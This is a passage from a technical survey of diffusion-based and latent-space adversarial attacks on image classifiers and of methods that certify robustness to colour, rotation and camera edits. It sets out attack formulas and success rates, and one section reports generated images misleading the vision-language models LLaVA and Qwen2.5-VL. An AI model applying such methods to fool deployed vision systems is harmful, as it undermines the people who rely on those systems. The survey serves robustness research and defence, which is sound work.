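Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use a diffusion model that works on pixels and takes a class label instead of a caption. Each of its steps draws the next image $\bar x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The attacker would like to draw from the same distribution on the condition that the target model answers $y_{tar}$. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying the density by the probability $p_f(y_{tar}\mid x)$. If the logarithm of that probability is roughly linear near the mean, with slope $g$, the product is another normal distribution of the same width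 whose centre has moved by $\sigma_t^2 g$. The attack adds this shift, scaled by a strength $s_a$:

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=\bar x_{t-1}+s_a\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_f(y_{tar}\mid \bar x_{t-1}).$$

One weakness of this method is that the classifier was trained on clean photographs but has to score noisy ones. Huang and Tang avoid this in their version for face recognition by having the classifier score the estimate of the finished picture.

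ScoreAdv also changes the starting code. When a picture is complete, the attack adds noise to it again, shifts the noisy version towards $y_{tar}$ and starts the next round from the result. It runs three rounds in all.

To attack a given photograph, the method first computes a saliency map $m$, which marks the regions that matter most for the correct label. At every step, it copies those regions from an equally noisy version $x^{ref}_{t-1}$ of the photograph:

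$$x_{t-1}=(1-m)\odot\tilde x_{t-1}+m\odot x^{ref}_{t-1}.$$

The attack keeps the main object close to the original and makes most of its changes to the rest of the picture, which is a sensible way to keep the label correct.

ScoreAdv was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate (the model whose gradients the attacker uses). It fooled ResNet-50 97.6% of the time and nine other networks 51.2% on average. AdvDiff, an earlier diffusion attack, reached 49.7% on the same nine, so ScoreAdv's gain is small. ScoreAdv's LPIPS was 0.124 and its FID was 44.9. Its FID isn't comparable with VENOM's 14.5, because FID depends on the reference set and the number of images.

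The face results are far more striking. Huang and Tang attacked one recognition network, IR152, with faces from the LFW collection and tested the results on two others. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time against MobileFace and 83.9% against FaceNet, while the best of seven rival attacks reached 24.0% and 26.3%. The margin may be this wide because the attack steers a realistic image generator towards a photograph of a target person. If the generated face does resemble the target, a match is the correct output for all three networks. To rule this out, viewers would have to compare each generated face with both the original person and the target, and Huang and Tang report no such test.

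In ScoreAdv too, the direction of change has no name. The class label stays fixed while the noise and the steps change.

### Similarity first, attack strength second

An attacker who starts from a photograph wants to change the classifier's output while keeping the picture the same. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, argue that pursuing both goals at once tends to damage the picture, because that is the easiest way to fool the classifier. Their method, APA, handles the two goals in separate stages. Preference alignment usually means tuning a generator towards images that people like, but APA uses two formulas as its preferences, one for similarity to the original photograph and one for attack strength.

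The first stage involves no classifier. It adds a small set of trainable weights $\Delta\theta$, known as LoRA, to Stable Diffusion and trains them on the one photograph by maximizing

$$R_s(\Delta\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t,t,c)\big\|^2 .$$

This is the ordinary training objective of a diffusion model applied to a single image. The tuned model tends to return that image even when the starting code is disturbed, whereas the untuned model can turn a slightly disturbed code into a visibly different image.

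In the second stage, APA runs DDIM backwards to find the starting code $z_T$, then changes the code to raise the surrogate classifier's loss. Each of ten rounds moves every entry of the code up or down by 0.04, following the sign of the accumulated gradient. No entry may end up more than 0.4 from its original value, a limit it reaches only if it moves the same way in every round.

APA has two additions that help its images fool networks other than the surrogate. The first also pushes the code during the last ten denoising steps, much as VENOM does. The second averages the finished picture with estimates from earlier steps, then resizes and brightens the mixtures at random before passing them to the surrogate, so that the search relies less on quirks of one network. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average success rate on nine other networks was 48.3% with neither addition, 54.9% with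 the pushes alone, 62.4% with the mixing alone and 75.3% with both.

Those figures come from a shortcut that skips the denoising steps when computing the gradient. When Jiang and colleagues computed the gradient through all the steps, success rose to 88.0%, and to 99.7% on ResNet-50 itself. They also report a baseline, which VENOM's transfer rates lack. The networks misclassified 6.8% of the untouched photographs and 7.6% of the photographs reproduced after the first stage, so nearly all of the 88% comes from the attack. In the same test, the colour shifts of Hosseini and Poovendran succeeded 36.4% of the time and the recolouring attack of Bhattad and colleagues 32.0%.

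The caption is the third place to intervene, and one version of APA changes the prompt embedding instead of the starting code. It fooled the other networks 62.1% of the time, and LPIPS fell from 0.23 to 0.09. This version produces more faithful pictures but is a much weaker attack, so the two-stage design eases the conflict between similarity and strength without removing it. The embedding that the search produces need not match any readable caption, which makes this another unnamed direction.

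### Does the picture still show what the text asks for?

When an attack starts from a caption, no original photograph supplies the label. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, take this problem more seriously than most. Their method, InSUR, looks for an image $x$ with

$$x\in\mathcal S(\text{Text})\quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal M(x)\in A_{\text{Text}},$$

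where $\mathcal S(\text{Text})$ contains every image that fits the caption and $A_{\text{Text}}$ every answer of the model $\mathcal M$ that contradicts it. The "uncertainty" in the title comes from the caption. A word like "canoe" fits countless pictures and leaves the surroundings open, and it isn't obvious which wrong answers should count.

InSUR's attack improves on the gradients that VENOM uses. Before each adversarial update, it takes up to four large denoising steps to get a rough preview of the finished image, and computes the gradient through that preview. With a ViT as surrogate, the preview raised average success from 43.3% to 60.1%. InSUR also runs an unattacked generation from the same noise and limits the distance between the two generations. It weakens the caption's influence near the edges of the image so that the background can vary more, which raised success by four points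 under a tight distance limit but did not raise it under a loose one.

The unattacked generation is also what makes the label check possible. Hu and colleagues call it an exemplar, and it serves as a twin of the attacked image. They count an attack only if the classifier recognizes the twin:

$$\text{relative success}=\frac{\text{number of images where the attack succeeds and the twin is correct}}{\text{number of images where the twin is correct}} .$$

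Suppose a network mislabels 28 of 100 unattacked pictures, and 35 of their attacked versions, including the same 28. The ordinary success rate is 35%. The relative rate is about 10%, because the attack changed 7 of the 72 pictures that the network had labeled correctly into errors.

Hu and colleagues also use a stricter definition of a wrong answer. Mistaking a great white shark for a tiger shark is a small error, and a generated shark may well look like either. They therefore use WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by category, and count an answer as wrong only if it falls outside a broader class. For the caption "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", any kind of boat is still correct. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, InSUR's relative success averaged 62.0% with the ordinary labels and 47.9% with the broad ones over six networks, including ResNet-50. When Hu and colleagues ran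 VENOM under the same rules, it reached 34.4% and 34.9%.

Under this check, an attacked picture presumably still shows a canoe if a classifier recognizes the unattacked version and the two pictures hardly differ. That inference is convincing for most images at InSUR's average LPIPS of about 0.03, although both recognition and similarity are measured with neural networks rather than by people. It is much less convincing for the three-dimensional objects that InSUR can also generate. The relative success rate for these was 92.2%, but LPIPS was 0.26 and ResNet-50 recognized only 21.5% of the unattacked objects.

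Some of the changes InSUR makes are easy to name. It added fog around a castle in one picture and altered the light on a jellyfish in another. But InSUR has no fog setting. The user supplies a whole caption, which stays fixed, and the search finds a direction of change that a viewer may or may not be able to name afterwards.

### A small test on vision-language models

Hu and colleagues also tested InSUR on two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They generated images against the small ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and then asked the two models whether each image showed a police car, an ambulance, a taxi or a school bus. The relative success rate was 22.2% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 35.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without the preview, the rates were 11.1% and 16.2%.

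The percentages are consistent with about 40 images, of which the models recognized 36 or 37 before the attack. The attack would then have succeeded on 8 images for LLaVA and 13 for Qwen. The preview seems to help, but the samples are too small to show by how much. The test shows that a picture made against an old and much smaller network can sometimes mislead a model with a very different design. It doesn't show how often such images would fool the strongest models of 2026, because LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025, and both versions have only seven billion parameters.

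### Transfer without any denoising

Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder are useful to an attacker even without the diffusion process. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, encode a photograph $x$ into a code $z$, adjust the code against a surrogate classifier $f$ and decode the result. They reduce

$$\mathcal L(z)=-\,\mathbb E_{t}\big[\ell\big(f(t(\mathrm{Dec}(z))),y\big)\big]+\lambda\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(|\mathrm{Dec}(z)_i-x_i|-\epsilon,\,0\big).$$

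The first term raises the surrogate's loss $\ell$, averaged over random resizings and crops $t$ of the picture, because an attack that works at only one size often fails on another network. The second term penalizes every pixel value that changes by more than $\epsilon=16/255$. Every ten steps, the attack also smooths the change in the code to remove blotches.

The decoder tends to turn small changes to the code into broad, soft changes to the image instead of fine speckle. Shaar and colleagues think this is why images made to fool convolutional networks also fool vision transformers so well. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled a ViT 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best of seven other attacks. On convolutional networks, it was slightly weaker than P2FA, a recent pixel-based attack. Its reported overall average success rate was 89.9%, or 88.7% excluding ResNet-50.

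The comparison may favor the method, because it enforces the pixel limit only through a penalty, whereas pixel attacks normally cut off every change at the limit. The average PSNR, a measure of pixel error, was 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.077 on the 0-to-1 scale. That change could not exceed 0.063 if every pixel stayed within the limit, so the typical image breaks it.

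The attack also succeeded 64.1% of the time against a target that used randomized smoothing, compared with 40.6% for the best alternative. As with the Shadow Attack, this does not violate any certificate, because a root-mean-square change of 0.077 moves a 224 by 224 photograph a Euclidean distance of about 30, ten times the largest certified radius quoted earlier for ImageNet.

People usually noticed the changes. Eight participants viewed images one at a time and said whether each was original or modified. They called 91.5% of the clean photographs original, but only 19.0% of the attacked ones. For DiffAttack, another diffusion-based attack that transfers much less well, the figure was 57.0%. Shaar and colleagues treat the results as a rough indication because the study was small. As in *SCOOTER*, participants judged whether an image had been modified, not what it showed.

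### Only the model's answer

A transfer attack needs a surrogate that resembles the target. Without one, the attacker can query the target itself, but many commercial services return only the top label. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour search worked under this restriction, but it searched over only two numbers. A latent code has many more, and the attacker can't tell from a single label which way to change them.

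Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe an earlier attack, Latent-HSJA. It searches the latent space of StyleGAN2 with HopSkipJump, a method for following a classifier's decision boundary, and makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label in fewer than 20,000 queries. They criticize it because it needs a separate generator for each kind of picture, such as faces, and loses detail when the generator reproduces the photograph.

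Their own attack, LGC, encodes the photograph $x_0$ as $z_s$ with an ordinary autoencoder and never uses the decoder $G$ to replace the photograph. It adds only the difference between two decoded pictures:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x_0+G(z)-G(z_s).$$

When $z=z_s$, the result is exactly $x_0$, even if the decoder reconstructs $x_0$ poorly. This removes the reconstruction error that Qiu and colleagues needed an extra search to correct in SemanticAdv.

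To find a direction, LGC starts from a code $z_b$ on the boundary between a right and a wrong answer. It tries $N$ small random steps $u_k$ and records $\phi=+1$ if the resulting image fools the model and $-1$ if it doesn't:

$$\hat n\approx\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\phi\big(x_0+G(z_b+\sigma u_k)-G(z_s)\big)\,u_k .$$

Steps into the wrong-answer region count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly straight across the boundary. The attack then follows a semicircle to a new boundary point, meant to be closer to $z_s$, and repeats the process.

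Khine and colleagues claim that adding differences "effectively doubles" the dimensions available to the search, but their theorem doesn't show this. They prove that if a code has $k$ entries, the set of all differences $G(y)-G(x)$ has dimension at most $2k$, which is only an upper bound. More importantly, both codes vary in the theorem, while in an attack on a given photograph one of them, $z_s$, is fixed. The reachable images are then the decoder's outputs, all shifted by the same amount, so they still have at most $k$ dimensions. The shift helps because it makes the set include the original photograph, and good solutions are likely to lie near it.

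After 5,000 queries, the attacked images had an LPIPS below 0.01 and an SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images, above 0.99. Images this similar to the originals almost certainly keep their true label. But changes this small can hardly alter hair colour or weather, so the attack is more like a small-norm attack than one that adds glasses, although Khine and colleagues call its perturbations semantic. Latent-HSJA and LGC both move along unnamed latent directions.

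### Success rates without human labels

All the methods in the table use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The image sets and test networks differ, so only large gaps between results are meaningful.

| Method | What the search changes | Other networks fooled | LPIPS | Check on the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VENOM | Denoising steps | 45% | 0.06 | Similarity scores |
| ScoreAdv | Starting noise and denoising steps | 51% | 0.12 | Similarity scores |
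| APA | Starting code | 88% | 0.23 | Similarity and aesthetic scores |
| APA, prompt version | Prompt embedding | 62% | 0.09 | Similarity and aesthetic scores |
| InSUR | Denoising steps | 62% (relative, including ResNet-50) | 0.03 | Classifier must recognize the unattacked twin |
| Latent Transfer Attack | Compressed code | 89% | 0.23 | Eight people: original or modified? |

All of these rates include images whose labels people have not confirmed. Such confirmation would matter most for the two attacks that transfer best, because they also change the images most.

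If a network mislabels a share $s$ of the attacked images, and a share $u$ no longer shows the right object, then the share of genuine adversarial examples is between $s-u$ and $s$. With $u=10\%$, the genuine share could be as low as 89% for a white-box success rate of 99%, and as low as 25% for a transfer rate of 35%. Invalid images distort transfer rates more because they tend to count as successes against every network.

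SD-NAE, an earlier attack that alters Stable Diffusion's prompt embedding, seems to be an example of this. When Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues tested it, its images fooled the target model, ResNet-50, 55% of the time and three networks not used in the attack between 51% and 62% of the time. An attack should work best on the model it has access to. The researchers also inspected the images and judged nearly half of them invalid, which would explain both the high transfer rates and the lack of any white-box advantage.

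Most of these experiments use between 1,000 and 2,500 images, fewer than the 4,800 that workers labelled for Poursaeed and colleagues, so human labels are affordable at this scale.

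## Certifying colour and geometric edits by bounding their formulas

Certificates are easiest to obtain for formula-defined edits, because the verifier can work out from the formula which images the edit can produce.

### Intervals and straight lines

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, and most neurons then apply ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. To get the lowest total, it uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. It then applies ReLU to both ends of the total's interval and passes the resulting intervals to the next layer.

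Take an edit with one setting $t$ between −1 and 1, and a network with two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,t+2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,2t).$$

Suppose the correct class leads the wrong one by $h_1-h_2$. The first neuron lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so the intervals only guarantee a lead of at least $1-2=-1$, and the proof fails. The real lead never falls below 1. The bound of −1 combines the first neuron's value at $t=-1$ with the second's at $t=1$, even though both neurons share the same $t$.

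Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping $t$ in the bounds. The first neuron's total is never negative, so $h_1=t+2$ exactly. For the second neuron, the verifier replaces the bent ReLU curve with a straight line above it. If the total $z$ can range from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the line is

$$\max(0,z)\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $z=2t$, $l=-2$ and $u=2$, this gives $h_2\le t+1$. The lead is therefore at least $(t+2)-(t+1)=1$, so the proof succeeds. The verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly work this way. Intervals are the special case in which every line has slope zero, as Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified geometric robustness*. In a deep network the gaps between the ReLU curves and their lines add up, so linear bounds can also fail to certify a robust network.

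### One angle, hundreds of pixels

To fill in a pixel of a rotated picture, the software turns the pixel's position back by the angle $\theta$ and lands at a point $(u,v)$ of the original, usually between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation mixes those four according to how close they are:

$$p(\theta)=\sum_{k,l}x_{k,l}\,\max(0,1-|u(\theta)-k|)\,\max(0,1-|v(\theta)-l|),$$

where $u$ and $v$ contain the sine and cosine of $\theta$. As the angle grows, the point travels along an arc through the original picture, and each time it enters a new cell of the grid, a different set of pixels takes over. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow one pixel of a handwritten digit. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians its value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44, so it barely moves at first and then drops steeply.

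A single angle determines every pixel of a rotated image, but a norm-ball verifier loses this connection if it receives only a separate interval for each pixel, running from its lowest to its highest value over the range of angles. Suppose that turning a digit darkens one pixel at the edge of a stroke and brightens its neighbour. The intervals also allow both pixels to be bright, or both dark, which no rotation produces. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 such intervals, and the value in each can vary independently. If the network misreads just one of the impossible images, the proof fails, even if the network reads every real rotation correctly.

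Linear bounds keep some of the connection, but Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier using them certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every blend of those images. An equal blend of an upright 1 and a 1 lying on its side is a faint cross, and a network that classifies both digits correctly may well classify the cross as something else. Better linear bounds can't fix this, so the verifier has to split a wide range of angles into parts and certify each one separately.

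### Semantify-NN: the edit as extra layers

Mohapatra and colleagues' method, Semantify-NN, expresses the edit as network layers placed before the classifier. If $g_x(\epsilon)$ is photograph $x$ edited with setting $\epsilon$, and $f$ is the classifier, the verifier analyses the combined network $f(g_x(\epsilon))$. The input to this network is $\epsilon$, so a range of hue shifts is a one-dimensional norm ball. Any norm-ball verifier works if it can put linear bounds on the added layers.

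Colour edits suit this design because a few ReLUs can reproduce them exactly. On a hue scale from 0 to 6, the red component is fully on from 0 to 1, falls to zero between 1 and 2, and comes back between 4 and 5. With $\sigma_i(h)=\max(0,h-i)$, that is

$$\phi_R(h)=1-\sigma_1(h)+\sigma_2(h)+\sigma_4(h)-\sigma_5(h).$$

Green and blue have similar formulas. The layer then scales the result by numbers that depend only on the pixel's saturation and lightness, which a hue shift does not change.

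A saturation shift moves each colour value towards or away from the pixel's grey level. If $R$ is the red value, $l$ the lightness and $s$ the saturation, the new red value is

$$l+\frac{R-l}{s}\,\min(\max(s+\epsilon,0),1),$$

and two ReLUs can do the clipping, since $\min(\max(s,0),1)=\sigma_0(s)-\sigma_1(s)$. Lightness also needs a tent-shaped function that is zero for black and white and one halfway between, where colours can be most vivid. (The paper's ReLU formula for the tent is upside down. The correct one is $\sigma_0(2l)-2\sigma_1(2l)+\sigma_2(2l)$.) Brightness and contrast have one setting each. They turn a pixel value $x$ into $(1+\epsilon_c)\,x+\epsilon_b$, clipped to the permitted range, which takes one extra ReLU layer.

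Straight-line bounds fit rotation much less well. The weight of an original pixel in a rotated one is zero at most angles and rises to as much as 1 within a very narrow range of angles. No straight line can follow such a spike closely, so the bounds are useful only for tiny ranges of rotation.

Semantify-NN has two ways to split the range. Explicit splitting runs a separate proof for each part, and the whole range is safe if every part is. The computation grows in proportion to the number of parts, and Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that rotation would need about 40,000. Implicit splitting takes less computation. It computes the range of each neuron's total for every part, then merges these into one range per neuron and builds a single set of lines that all the parts share. The merged range is often much narrower than the one the verifier would get from the unsplit interval, so the lines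 fit better.

The table gives the average edit size that the method certified for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The last column gives an upper limit on the true robustness, found by a grid search for the smallest edit that fools the network.

| Edit | Interval for each pixel | Edit layers | Edit layers and splitting | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (full circle = 6) | 0.0067 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
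| Saturation | 0.0035 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness | 0.0010 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Rotation | – | 0.008° | 10.65° | 30.81° |

For hue, the proofs cover shifts of up to 108° around the colour wheel and the attack succeeds at 118°, which leaves only 10° undecided. For rotation, the proofs reach only about a third of the angle at which the attack succeeds. The rotation gap was smaller on simpler images. A LeNet network for MNIST digits was certified up to 43.3° and attacked successfully at 48.0°, while the figures for a fully connected network for traffic signs were 31.5° and 33.4°. The widest networks in these tests were fully connected, with five or six layers of up to 2,048 neurons.

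These averages come from 200 test images with randomly chosen target classes, so the guarantees seem to rule out only one wrong class per image. A guarantee against every wrong class could be weaker.

The paper's results tables give running times only for whole-pixel shifts and for covering part of the picture with a square patch. Both have finitely many settings, so Mohapatra and colleagues tried them all, in at most 1.4 seconds. Rotation must have taken far longer, because they certified it half a degree at a time, with 100 implicit parts in each step. Certifying 43.3° therefore took at least 87 separate proofs.

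### DeepG: sample, fit, correct

Balunović and colleagues put no layers in front of the classifier. Their system, DeepG, treats the whole edit, interpolation included, as one function from the settings $\kappa$ to a pixel value $p(\kappa)$, and looks for one line below that function and one above it. For the lower line it proceeds as follows:

1. Sample settings $\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_N$ from the range and compute the pixel's value at each.
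2. Fit the line $b+w^T\kappa$ that stays at or below all the sampled values while keeping the average gap as small as possible:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[p(\kappa_i)-(b+w^T\kappa_i)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad b+w^T\kappa_i\le p(\kappa_i).$$

3. Find a limit on how far the line rises above the true value anywhere in the range, and lower the line by that amount.

In the third step, DeepG turns the guess into a proven bound by bounding the slope of the violation $v(\kappa)=b+w^T\kappa-p(\kappa)$. With one setting, if the slope within an interval of width $d$ is never steeper than $L$, the violation there is at most its value at the midpoint plus $Ld/2$. DeepG keeps splitting the interval where this limit is highest until the highest limit is within a tolerance of the largest violation it has computed.

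For the digit pixel above, the fitted line is $1.07-0.90\,\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle. It touches the samples at 0.1 and 0.7 radians but lies above the curve at some unsampled angles between 0 and $\pi/4$. The search finds a violation of 0.08. Adding the tolerance of 0.02, DeepG lowers the line by 0.10 to $0.97-0.90\,\varphi$, which stays at or below the curve at every angle in the range. The random samples affect how closely the line fits but not whether it is valid. DeepG repeats this for every pixel and passes the lines to DeepPoly.

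Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG, which bounds the whole edit as one function, with an approach similar to Semantify-NN that gives DeepPoly separate linear bounds for each addition and multiplication in the edit. For horizontal and vertical shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of the images and the other approach certified 14%. Bounding each operation separately adds a little slack, which accumulates over the many operations in an interpolated edit.

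DeepG's main tests used 100 images per dataset, and the certified rates are shares of the images that the network classified correctly. The networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) had 9,618 neurons, and the one for CIFAR-10 had 45,216.

| Edit | Intervals | DeepG | Fooled by 100 random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels each way | 0.0% | 77.0% | 1.0% |
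| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling up to 20% | 19.1% | 70.8% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2° and shearing 2% | 0.0% | 54.2% | 5.6% |

For CIFAR-10 rotations, 98.6% of the images have either a certificate or a successful attack. Combined edits are harder to decide. When scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness edits are applied together, 66% of the digits have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

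The rates also depend on how the network was trained. For shifts of up to two pixels, DeepG certified 12% of the digits with an ordinary MNIST network, 46.5% after training on shifted digits, and 77% after adding adversarial training against pixel noise. The noise training probably helps because the slack in the pixel bounds resembles pixel noise in the network's input.

Balunović and colleagues also tested two much larger CIFAR-10 networks on rotations of up to 2°. They certified 91.1% of the correct answers from ResNet-Tiny, which has 312,000 neurons, taking 528 seconds per image. For ResNet-18, which has 558,000 neurons, they certified 82.2% of correct answers at 1,652 seconds per image, but the network classified only 40.2% of ordinary images correctly. Computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds, so nearly all the time went into carrying them through the network. Yuan and colleagues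 later used DeepG as a baseline for their certificates based on image generators.

### Faster proofs and larger pictures

Cohen and colleagues rebuilt DeepG for graphics processors as Super-DeepG. They proved that, for an edit with one setting, the best-fitting line touches at least one sample, so the program can compute the best line through each sample in parallel and keep the best one overall. In the correction step, a fixed grid replaces repeated splitting. Super-DeepG then passes the bounds to the verifier as a custom first layer, combining DeepG's precision with Semantify-NN's layout.

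For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.4, and both versions certified 98% of all test images. Some of this 526-fold speedup comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an older processor without a graphics card. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, the time fell from 40 minutes to under 8 seconds.

Their experiments also show how much it helps to split the range into smaller intervals. Super-DeepG certified 86 of the 100 digits with 6° intervals and 98 with 1° intervals, which was every digit that the network got right. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) certified 91 digits with 6° intervals by using several lines per pixel, but its exact solver is slow on large networks. FGV, a verifier that relies on plain intervals, splits the range much more finely. On a CIFAR-10 network trained specially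 for it, FGV certified 63% of images by cutting 20 degrees into 100,000 pieces, in about a second per image. On DeepG's network it stopped improving at 23%, however finely it split the range, while Super-DeepG reached 65%.

The largest standard benchmark in Cohen and colleagues' tests is TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Their network had no training for geometric edits and classified 59% of the test images correctly. Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations of up to 5°, 36% for scaling by up to 2% and 48% for shearing by up to 2%. Certifying the rotations took 500 intervals and 3.7 seconds per image.

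Other recent work extends the range of edits. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) considers scenes in which several objects undergo different transformations. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, certify movements of the camera when the subject is flat, such as a road sign. If the camera turns sideways by $\psi$, the pixel in column $u$ takes its value from column

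$$u_0=x_c+f\,\frac{f\sin\psi+(u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi-(u-x_c)\sin\psi},$$

where $f$ is the focal length and $x_c$ the central column. The division is new compared with a rotation of the picture, and it breaks down where the denominator reaches zero. In their experiments this happens only beyond 72°, far outside the ranges they certify.

For sideways turns of up to 5°, they certified 25% of MNIST images, 7% of CIFAR-10 images and none of the traffic signs. Results were little better for a classifier used to tell pilots whether the runway is visible, with 16% of images certified for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of up to 1°.

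Durand and colleagues' proofs don't establish their conclusion that such networks can be highly vulnerable to camera motion. Their verifier is complete only with respect to the pixel bounds, so when it finds a failure, some image within those bounds fools the network, but a moving camera might never produce that image. The verifier also timed out 178 times on the traffic signs. Durand and colleagues name splitting as the usual remedy for wide ranges, and Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that it would raise the rates. An attack that used only real camera angles would show how many of the networks' failures are genuine.

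Full-size ImageNet networks have so far required a weaker kind of guarantee. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) searches the edit's few parameters directly for the worst case, using only the network's outputs, instead of bounding pixel values. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, take a similar approach and handle networks from ResNet-34 to ResNet-152 as well as vision transformers. Their method estimates how fast the network's output can change between the parameter values it tries. If the estimate is too low, the method can label a fragile network robust. They give conditions under which this cannot happen and found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks, but outside those conditions the result is strong evidence rather than proof.

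### What a certificate for "10 degrees" covers

Semantify-NN, DeepG and Super-DeepG give deterministic guarantees, whereas randomized smoothing gives probabilistic ones for the same edits. The remaining doubt concerns arithmetic, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while computers round, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. An image very close to the boundary between two classes could therefore get a different answer in practice. The winner of that competition, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds and splits the problem wherever they are too loose. It now accepts transformers and trigonometric functions, so it's possible to verify more types of network than in 2019, although their size is still limited.

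The guarantee also applies only to the exact formula. Semantify-NN weights neighbouring pixels by their straight-line distance and DeepG by their horizontal and vertical distances, so the two methods certify slightly different sets of images as rotations. The result also depends on how empty areas are filled. For sideways camera turns of up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images when they filled the missing area with black and 42% when they repeated the edge pixels. Each new edit needs its own formula and its own limit on how fast the pixels can change, which rules out learned edits such as adding eyeglasses.

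## Certifying edits by randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many randomly edited copies of a picture, takes a vote over its answers, and derives a guarantee from the result. Smoothing needs only these answers and doesn't have to follow the edit through the network's layers, so the network can have any size or design. For this reason, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the method the state of the art in robustness certification.

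### A vote over brightened copies

Take a photograph $x$ and an ordinary classifier $f$, the base classifier. Draw a random number $\beta$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, add it to every pixel value and let $f$ classify the result. After many repetitions, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class with the most votes:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P_{\beta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)}\big(f(x+\beta)=c\big).$$

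Suppose class $A$ gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and no other class gets more than $p_B$. If an attacker brightens the photograph by $b$, the copies become $x+b+\beta$, and their total brightening still follows a normal distribution, centred on $b$ instead of 0. The attack changes how often each level of brightness comes up, but not the class $f$ assigns at that level.

Class $A$ loses the most votes if $f$ answers $A$ at exactly the levels that the attack makes rarer, which are all those below some cut-off. For $A$ to have had the share $p_A$ before the attack, the cut-off must be at $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. After the attack, $A$ keeps a share of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-b/\sigma)$. A rival gains most if its votes all lie at the bright end, and its share can then rise to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+b/\sigma)$. Class $A$ stays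 ahead as long as $b$ is smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

and the same limit holds for darkening. With $\sigma=0.2$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$,

$$R=0.1\times(2.326+2.326)\approx0.47,$$

which is almost half the range from black to white. No better range is possible from the vote shares alone, because a base classifier that answers $A$ below 0.47 and something else above it would produce exactly these shares.

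Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used the same radius formula with independent noise on every pixel. They certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet pictures within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, added the noise to the setting of an edit instead of to the pixels. The formula stays the same, but $R$ now measures brightness instead of distance. A brightening of 0.47 moves a 224 by 224 colour photograph a Euclidean distance of about 180, which is sixty times the largest certified radius quoted earlier for ImageNet.

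### Samples, clipped pixels and the voting classifier

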